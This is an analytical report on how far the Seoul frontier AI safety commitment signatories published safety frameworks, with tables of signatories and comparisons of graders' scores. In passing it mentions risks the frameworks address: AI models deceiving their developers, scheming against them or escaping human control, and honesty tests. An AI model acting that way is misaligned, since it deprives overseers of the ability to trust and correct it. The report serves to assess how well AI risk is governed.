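| Companies | Sixteen in May 2024, later twenty | At least eleven, seven of them Seoul signatories |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Economic effects of AI, and its quality across languages and cultures |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Statistics on how people use their systems |
| What companies test | Whether a model has reached a threshold | How well a model works in neglected languages and settings |
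| Deadline | Paris summit, for the framework | Next summit, for the statistics |
| Promise to stop development | Yes, if risks cannot stay below the company's thresholds | None |
| Reporting channel | None specified | The Hiroshima reporting framework, among others |
| Named checker | None | None |

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through established mechanisms such as the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Anyone could read those reports, which looks like an improvement on Seoul, but filing one is weak evidence that a company has kept its commitments. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that runs the framework, states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". An analysis of the Hiroshima reports by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that their format makes companies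 hard to compare and recommended stronger verification of the companies' answers.

It would be easy to check whether companies had published usage statistics under the first New Delhi commitment by the next summit. But a company could plausibly claim to have kept its promise by releasing a single chart of its customers' ten most common tasks, even if the chart was of little use to a labour ministry. Judging whether the statistics are useful would require an agreed standard, as judging safety frameworks does.

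Bhatia and colleagues see a similar danger in the commitment on languages. They call it a massive step forward but warn that it could become a "box-checking exercise". Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing benchmark. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and they want companies to publish the results of their internal tests regularly. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but Bhatia and colleagues object that this lets a company choose who tests its models.

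### India's reasons and the critics' objection

India had a reasoned case for its agenda. It was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits, and most of the countries it wanted to speak for will use advanced AI long before they build any. On posters around Delhi, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". Vaishnaw said that the commitments put India at the front of a "global south-led perspective on AI governance", which balances innovation with equity and real-world impact.

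On this view, a model that gives a farmer bad advice in Marathi is also a governance failure. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a note from another consultancy, says that Indian officials tried to broaden the meaning of AI governance and that safety "was not a core summit theme". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that she liked the emphasis on welfare and happiness, and that no Western summit would have dared to adopt it.

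The summit can also be defended on practical grounds. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build frontier models almost exclusively in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so the rest of the world has little leverage over how they do it. If he is right, a summit of about ninety governments may achieve more by asking companies for usage data and better language support, which they also have commercial reasons to provide, than by asking them to account for their thresholds. This is a good argument against expecting the summit to enforce anything, but a weaker one against checking what companies have published, because that takes no leverage.

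A co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises discussions of AI risk around the summits, argued that the new pledges do not address frontier risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

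Brakel's description is accurate, and the company leaders' speeches support his sense of urgency. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work, could arrive within five years. Both men have products to sell, but their forecasts concern the kind of system for which the Seoul signatories had promised to set limits.

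The new commitments do not cancel the old ones, and a company can publish usage statistics while keeping to its safety framework. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements. But the summit was a missed opportunity, because leaders of several of the most important Seoul signatories stood on stage with the host government and made new promises without accounting for their earlier ones.

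The Indian government was courting AI companies and may have been reluctant to embarrass them by asking whether they had kept the Seoul commitments. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, much of it from Indian conglomerates. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of an Indian data-centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. Perrigo compared the summit to a trade fair, as he had the Paris summit. However, India's stated reasons are enough to explain its agenda.

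### The International AI Safety Report 2026

One official document, the International AI Safety Report 2026, does count safety frameworks. It came out on 3 February, about two weeks before the summit opened. Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

Bengio and his co-authors report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They add that most work on managing these risks remains voluntary. They also report little evidence on how well many of the safeguards work in practice, which makes it harder to judge whether the frameworks are adequate.

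Governments commissioned the report, so its count has an official standing that trackers lack. But a formal review also needs findings about individual signatories, and the total of twelve does not identify those without a framework. Subtracting twelve from twenty does not give their number either, because the total covers a single calendar year, includes both new and revised frameworks, and is not based on the Seoul list. It would omit a signatory that met the deadline by publishing a framework in 2024 and then left it unchanged, and it could include a company that never signed at Seoul. METR also counted twelve, but its figure covers every company with a published policy by December 2025, regardless of the year of publication.

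The report's purpose explains much of this, since the report avoids recommending particular policies, let alone judging companies. A government that wanted a review could have asked the report's writers or the secretariat for a supplement listing each signatory and the date of its framework. The list would have needed regular updates because companies often revise their frameworks, and Anthropic changed its own that same month.

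The declaration that governments issued in New Delhi mentions neither the report nor its findings on companies. Bhatia and colleagues cite the report for a finding closer to the summit's interests, that AI systems perform unevenly, and particularly poorly in languages other than English.

### Plans for Geneva

The Asia Group reports that Switzerland announced during the New Delhi summit that it would host the next one in Geneva in 2027, but gives no exact date. The companies' usage statistics are due by then, but there is no sign so far of an official plan to review either set of promises.

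Partnership on AI, an outside non-profit, has offered to do some of the work. Its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises to track what has become of the commitments from past and future summits, including Seoul, in time for the Swiss meeting. It also calls for standardised monitoring, so that governments, researchers and communities can test companies' claims themselves. Several Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, helped found Partnership on AI, so readers will want to know how it reached its results. Unless the Swiss government or the summit gives it a mandate, its work will amount to another unofficial tracker.

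## How many signatories have published a safety framework?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a safety framework. Eleven frameworks were public around the time of the Paris summit, and NVIDIA's was public by March 2025. METR still listed the same twelve signatories at the end of 2025. IBM and Samsung have published documents that METR treats separately, and the other six signatories have published nothing that METR counts.

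### METR's list

METR traces the idea of a frontier safety policy to its own work in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In August 2024 METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It published a comparison of twelve companies' policies in March 2025 and revised it that December. A companion web page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, links to each company's document and lists the signatories that have not published one.

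METR has no mandate from any summit, and it has an interest in the result. It proposed the kind of document it now counts, has written sample frameworks, and invites companies that want to write one to get in touch, so a high count would make its idea look successful. But it also names the companies that have published nothing, and it warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents. Readers can check the count by following the links.

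METR does not formally define a framework. In practice, it seems to ask whether a company wrote the document to evaluate and manage severe risks from AI. It also looks for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, but a company can be listed without all nine. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are listed although METR finds no capability thresholds in their frameworks. Being listed therefore shows very little more than that a company has published a framework. The missing capability thresholds do not by themselves put the three companies in breach of the Seoul commitments, which allow other kinds of threshold.

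### The twenty signatories

The Seoul text sets the deadline as the summit in France, without giving a date. The table uses 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, as did The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group that has its own tracker. Where a document's exact publication date is uncertain, the table gives a date range.

| Signatory | Document | First published | Public by 10 February 2025? | Latest known status |
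|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Probably February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
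| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024 | Yes | Version 3.0, December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance practices | By March 2025 | Doubtful | Outside METR's count, late 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | | No | None, late 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Probably by September 2024 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
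| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | | No | None, late 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | | No | None, late 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By early February 2025 | Yes | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Probably not | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Between November 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Version 2, December 2025 |
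| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework, for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Doubtful | Outside METR's count, late 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | No | None, late 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 | As a draft | Renamed framework, June 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai | None | | No | None, late 2025 |
| 01.AI | None | | No | None, late 2025 |

For most companies, the latest known status is about a year old. METR appears to have stopped naming the signatories without a framework. Its later page, *Published company policies*, lists successive versions of Anthropic's policy up to 3.4 but mentions neither Seoul nor the companies without a framework. If Mistral or Zhipu quietly published a first framework in late 2026, the table may not include it.

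Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The three Chinese signatories and the only French one have not published any.

### The rush before Paris

Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all appear to have published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, though they had known about the deadline since May 2024. They account for six of the eleven frameworks on METR's list at the time. File names in the links in METR's March 2025 report suggest that Amazon and xAI finished close to the deadline. Amazon's ends in "2-7-final-2-9", presumably because the text was finalised on 7 February and again on 9 February, and the name of xAI's draft includes the date of the summit's opening day. The evidence is weakest for G42, but METR seems to list companies in order of publication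 and puts G42 between Meta and Cohere. Google, which already had a framework, published a revised one shortly before the summit.

The Seoul deadline is the most likely reason that five companies from North America and one from the Gulf finished their frameworks in the same ten days. No American or European law yet required such a document. METR also describes the documents from IBM and Samsung as responses to the Seoul commitments.

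The commitments deserve less credit for the earliest frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before they promised anything at Seoul. Magic probably also published before it signed. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four published frameworks and thirteen promised ones. If thirteen of the sixteen signatories had only promised a framework, three had published one, presumably the three companies METR had compared in August. The fourth publisher was therefore not yet a signatory, and Magic is the only company on METR's list that fits.

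### Twelve of twenty, ten of sixteen

The share of signatories with a framework depends on which companies one counts and on what one accepts as a framework.

| Count | Published | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories, METR's list of early 2025 | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| The same, without xAI's draft | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| All signatories, once NVIDIA had published | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 | 10 | 16 | 62.5% |
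| The four that joined in February 2025 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| All signatories, with IBM and Samsung | 14 | 20 | 70% |

METR's summary lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, were among the four companies that signed later, so the count is 12 of all 20 signatories, or 10 of the original 16. It is easy to arrive at "12 of 16", or 75%, by mistake, because the summary gives the number of publishers within a few lines of the number of original signatories. Accepting the documents from IBM and Samsung as frameworks does give 12 of the original 16, but those are not the same twelve companies as METR's.

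"Ten of sixteen" can also mislead, because it has been used for two nearly opposite results. By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen signatories published a framework. The Midas Project reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil at least one component of the promise. The ITU breaks down The Midas Project's result as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. The first two groups add up to ten, the same as METR's count, so the two organisations most likely agreed about who had published and differed only because The Midas Project also judged the contents.

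### xAI's draft

The hardest case among the twelve is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On the day of the deadline, it had an eight-page draft that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and so to none of the models it was then selling or building (xAI, 2025).

It also set no thresholds. For the risk of misuse, xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and gave the limit for each as "X%" with an example in brackets. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test's questions in their own fields, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. If xAI had adopted its own example, a model as capable as the leading ones would have needed safeguards that cut its score by more than half before release. xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the thresholds in a future version.

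xAI planned to release that version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the date had passed without one, citing The Midas Project. xAI had also posted the draft under a file name dated 20 February, with the same promise of an update within three months, but it missed that date as well.

The finished version is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline. It no longer applies only to future models, and it sets two numerical limits for release. A model can be released only if it answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The February draft also used one half as its example figure. xAI still had no numerical limit for cyberattacks and relied on training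 its models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

METR counted xAI's February document but marked it as a draft, which seems fair. xAI had published something by the deadline, and it showed readers which dangers the company took seriously. But xAI had promised thresholds in Paragraph II of the commitments, and a framework that left them blank could not have stopped the release of any model. Under a strict publication check, xAI's date would be August 2025, and ten signatories would have met the deadline.

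### IBM and Samsung

METR describes IBM's document as a summary of the company's existing AI governance practices and does not consider it a framework for severe risks. Samsung's document has the right title, but METR calls it an "on-device" framework. On-device AI runs on the phone or appliance itself, so the models have to be small and are unlikely to be frontier models in the sense of the Seoul commitments. Samsung may have sensibly described the risks of the AI it makes without addressing the risks the commitments cover.

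METR has described these two companies slightly differently in different places. Its March 2025 report listed them in a footnote as companies with "similar documents", which is more favourable than the wording on its web page. IBM also differs less from some of the twelve than the count suggests. Cohere's framework is on the list, but the risks it covers are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR notes that it concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers. These are serious harms, but the ministers at Seoul had been thinking of biological weapons and models that evade human control. Depending on how strict they were, another compiler might have excluded Cohere or included IBM.

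### The six without a framework

According to the late 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR gives no reasons, and none of the six is known to have publicly explained why.

In February 2025, each of the six signatories without a published framework could have argued that it did not build frontier models. But Naver, G42 and Magic published frameworks though they were not obviously closer to the frontier. A company that relies on this defence could say so in a page or two and explain what it would do if its models caught up. METR offers a sample text for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Publishing nothing is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company thinks it is exempt or has forgotten.

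Mistral's missing framework attracted the most attention because the deadline fell at the summit in Paris, where the company is based. The Midas Project named Mistral among the companies that had fallen short. Inflection's missing framework is odd because its co-founder Reid Hoffman had looked forward to discussing it at the summit. The Technology Innovation Institute, one of two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, has not published a framework either, but the other, G42, has.

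*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a parallel set of Chinese promises that seventeen companies signed in December 2024. Zhipu was one of them, judging by Singer's figures. Like the Seoul commitments, the Chinese promises cover red-teaming and openness about what models can do, but they don't include setting red lines and saying what a company will do when a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Two weeks before the Paris summit, he hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments there and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but no framework followed.

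Singer's explanation concerns the wording of the Chinese promises, so it offers only a hint about why these three companies have published nothing. Perhaps they see little need for a public document because they already answer to a regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of many public AI services in China must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But these assessments deal mostly with content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophic risks.

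The companies also had a model to copy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, including biological threats and loss of control. A Chinese signatory could have based its own framework on this one without borrowing from an American competitor.

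### New frameworks since December 2025

No signatory is known to have published a first framework since METR's December 2025 report. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate study from the same month, also covers twelve developers. In May 2026, the *Featured Research* section of METR's home page still referred to twelve published policies. This is weak evidence, because METR was describing its older report and may not have updated the number.

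Companies have revised existing frameworks more often than they have published new ones. Anthropic went from version 2.2 to 3.4 of its framework, and released four of the new versions between February and May 2026. For some of these revisions, the law has probably become a stronger motive than the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. xAI renamed its document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in a version whose file name is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI also uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and cites the code as their source.

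The laws came too late to explain why any of the twelve first published a framework. All twelve had done so by March 2025, four months before the European code appeared and six months before California's governor signed the bill.

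## What did independent graders find in the frameworks?

Outside graders have found most of the published safety frameworks thin. Anthropic ranked first in all four main rankings, but two graders gave it only a B- on this subject and another scored its framework at 34%. The graders work mostly from public documents and use different standards. Only The Midas Project based its whole assessment on what companies had promised at Seoul.

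### Grades against the Seoul promise

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker covers the sixteen original signatories. The group judged that ten of them had not fulfilled every component of the promise. It also gave letter grades in its announcement of 19 February 2025. Anthropic's B- was the highest, and six companies got an F.

The announcement gives no weights or formula for the grades, so an outsider could not recalculate them. The tracker's author presented them as a personal judgement of how good each policy was on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. The grades therefore mostly reflect how adequate the policies were, and only to a small extent whether developers followed them.

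Ten companies failed at least one component. The other six fulfilled all of them, but none got more than a B-, probably because of their thresholds, which The Midas Project found vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own or deceive their developers.

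The announcement does not name the six companies that got an F, but they are very probably the six of the original sixteen that had nothing that METR counted in its list from early 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. This could be wrong if The Midas Project gave xAI's unfinished draft an F and graded the documents from IBM or Samsung more leniently. Failing a component was not enough for an F, since ten companies did so, including Meta, which had published a full framework before the deadline.

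The ITU, a United Nations agency, then repeated the tracker's count of how many companies had met the commitments in its 2025 governance report, and concluded that corporate engagement was uneven. No summit had done this. But the agency described no check of its own. Its footnote reads only "Seoul Commitment Tracker", with no author or date, although most of the neighbouring footnotes have both. The date matters because a tracker can change after someone cites it.

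The ITU also left out the letter grades, so its readers learn that six companies "fully met the commitments" but not that the best of them earned a B-. It did not say which companies belonged in which group either, so a government could not have used the passage to ask a particular company for an explanation.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements* does not grade the twelve frameworks, but records which of nine elements each one contains and provides excerpts. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. A company that doesn't do this may underestimate how dangerous its model is.

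Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments includes a promise to stop that covers both development and deployment, and METR's table also allows a rough check of it. METR finds conditions for halting both in six frameworks: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. On this reading, half of the published frameworks leave out at least part of the promise.

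The excerpts show why thresholds are hard to compare even when companies set them. Most of the companies cover biological weapons but measure the danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta defines its highest threshold by whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so whether a model crosses it depends partly on what other companies' models can already do. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold for novices and stay below Meta's highest one.

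### A test borrowed from other industries

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, set a much harder test. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compares the twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Siméon Campos, a critic of the Paris summit, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers used 65 criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring of whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

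A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's four scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% average 34%.

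The table gives SaferAI's scores and, in the last column, the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | METR's elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 9 |
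| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |

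METR and SaferAI broadly agree on which frameworks are the most complete. But SaferAI gives scores of 18 to 34% to the six frameworks that contain all of METR's elements. A framework can mention every expected subject without giving much detail on any of them.

SaferAI calls risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension. No company scores above 28% on it, and even a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would reach only 39%. The median score for risk identification is slightly lower, at 16% compared with 17%. Most companies score close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet described.

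One criterion in risk analysis is whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each area of danger, either as a number, such as an amount of economic damage, or as a scenario. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It sets the maximum for malicious use at more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It sets no maximum for loss of control, and xAI scored 50%. Meta scored 75% because it described catastrophic outcomes in each of its areas, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

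Another criterion is whether companies combine severity with probability, for example by accepting at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. No company scored above 10%. xAI's figure describes the kind of disaster the company wants to prevent, but not how likely it would have to be before xAI held back a model.

SaferAI also scored the commitment to stop, and no company got more than 50%. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI reached that score, each with a gap or a hedge in its commitment. OpenAI commits to halting development when a model reaches a critical threshold, but does not discuss withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic uses weaker language about deployment than about training. xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". METR is stricter than SaferAI on this point and does not count xAI among the companies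 with conditions for halting development, presumably because shutting down a running system is not the same as halting development.

The best individual scores often went to companies with poor totals. Amazon scored 74% for its measures to protect model weights, which it describes over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. Naver scored 90% for saying it will repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increases sixfold. G42 scored 90% for a committee of named officers responsible for risk, while ten of the other eleven companies scored zero or close to it. All twelve scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

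SaferAI took the best score on each criterion and calculated that a company adopting all of its competitors' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. This is plausible because a company can set up a risk committee or an internal audit with methods that banks have used for years, whereas measuring the danger of a new model is still a research problem.

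G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as it discloses in the study. The high score may still be fair, since a company advised by risk specialists should do well on a test that such specialists designed. METR also found all nine elements in the framework. But a similar grade from another organisation would be stronger evidence, and neither of the two broader rankings covers G42.

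The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the table describe an earlier round of frameworks.

### The AI Safety Index

The index itself is broader. For its fourth edition, from July 2026, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades. Seven of the companies are Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed. The remaining thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung, have no grade.

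Safety frameworks account for one sixth of the Future of Life Institute's overall result. The institute sorts its indicators into six equally weighted domains, one of which covers safety frameworks and has four indicators. The other five cover subjects such as present harms, risk assessment and whistleblower protection. A separate indicator, in the information-sharing domain, deals with the Seoul commitments. Its share of the overall result cannot be determined because reviewers may weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit.

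For frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, just one step below xAI, although neither has published a framework. Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no framework either, got an F. The institute explains that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams, though one reviewer dismissed the signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". Because companies could earn credit without a framework, the grades can't replace a check of whether each company published one.

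The reviewers' remarks about the published frameworks resemble SaferAI's. They found few numerical thresholds and little independent oversight. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, reviewers could not tell who has the authority to stop a release. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had not named anyone to decide what happens when a model crosses one.

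The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is the most serious finding for the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

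The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its framework if it explains the change in public, so a weaker framework is not automatically a breach. But SaferAI had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company that gives no reason for a change falls short of the Seoul text, whether or not the change was sensible.

Public grading shows little sign of having raised the results. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few grades in the previous edition, which covered eight companies, were above a C. Since then, Meta has risen from a D to a D+, while OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and changes in conduct outside the frameworks also affect the totals. The grades might also have been worse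 without the index.

### Why the rankings differ

AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored seven companies as of July 2025, but it has no category for frameworks as such. Risk assessment accounts for 27% of the total score, preventing a model from scheming against its developers for 21%, and supporting safety research for 14%. The rest covers misuse, security, sharing information and planning.

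Five companies appear in all three of the scored rankings. The Midas Project's announcement gives a grade only for Anthropic.

| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall | AI Lab Watch, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 5% |
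| xAI | 16% | D | F | 3% |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in every column. The graders disagree mainly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

SaferAI explains the difference by what each grader examined. It read only the frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for relying more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader rankings also count published research and model cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show.

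The category scores from AI Lab Watch support this explanation. Meta got 28% for supporting safety research and at most 2% in any other category. After weighting, research accounts for about four of Meta's five points, and its detailed framework added almost nothing. SaferAI's study would not have given Google DeepMind a higher score for having a large research programme.

Meta's one-point lead is also too small to mean much. SaferAI's scale jumps from 25% to 50% to 75%, and according to the study, reasonable evaluators might disagree about where a passage belongs. If another evaluator moved a few of Google DeepMind's scores up one step, it could overtake Meta. The scores show that the two frameworks are about equally explicit, but they don't show that Meta is the safer company.

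The framework grades in the index are similar to SaferAI's results, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two assessments were fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, months later and with newer versions of some frameworks. But if SaferAI's criteria omit something important, the reviewers could easily have missed it too.

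### Companies' answers and objections to the criteria

Several companies had, in effect, already responded to these criteria in their frameworks. In an excerpt printed by METR, Microsoft says qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Google DeepMind says it attaches no acceptable level of risk to its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because those thresholds are exploratory. Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating models because, in its view, research on how likely they are lacks mature methods.

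Microsoft's point is reasonable, because a precise number based on a bad test would give false comfort. The Seoul commitments do not require numbers, and SaferAI gives credit for thresholds described in words if they are specific. Cohere's argument is weaker, because poor evidence about a danger is also a reason to test for it, although a company whose models are far from the frontier has less need to.

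The Future of Life Institute also invited companies to answer a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the index began.

Not answering the survey can lower a company's grade, because completing it is one of the indicators. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could fairly object that this measures agreement with a political demand, and that a developer can manage its risks well without supporting it. Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, so the objection applies to the overall grades but not to the framework grades.

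The main objection to SaferAI's criteria is that they hold a young field to the standards of old ones. Its researchers concede much of this, calling the benchmark aspirational and writing in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that low scores "may be natural", given how long other industries have had to develop their practices. Much of aviation's safety knowledge, for example, came from accidents over decades. The researchers answer that some AI disasters could be irreversible, which would leave no room to learn that way, and that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

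The 54% figure also supports them, since every practice behind it already appears in some company's framework. This makes it hard for a large company to argue that youth alone explains a score of 20%, though it doesn't prove that one company could adopt every practice. Amazon's security measures, for instance, may depend on infrastructure that Magic or Cohere does not have.

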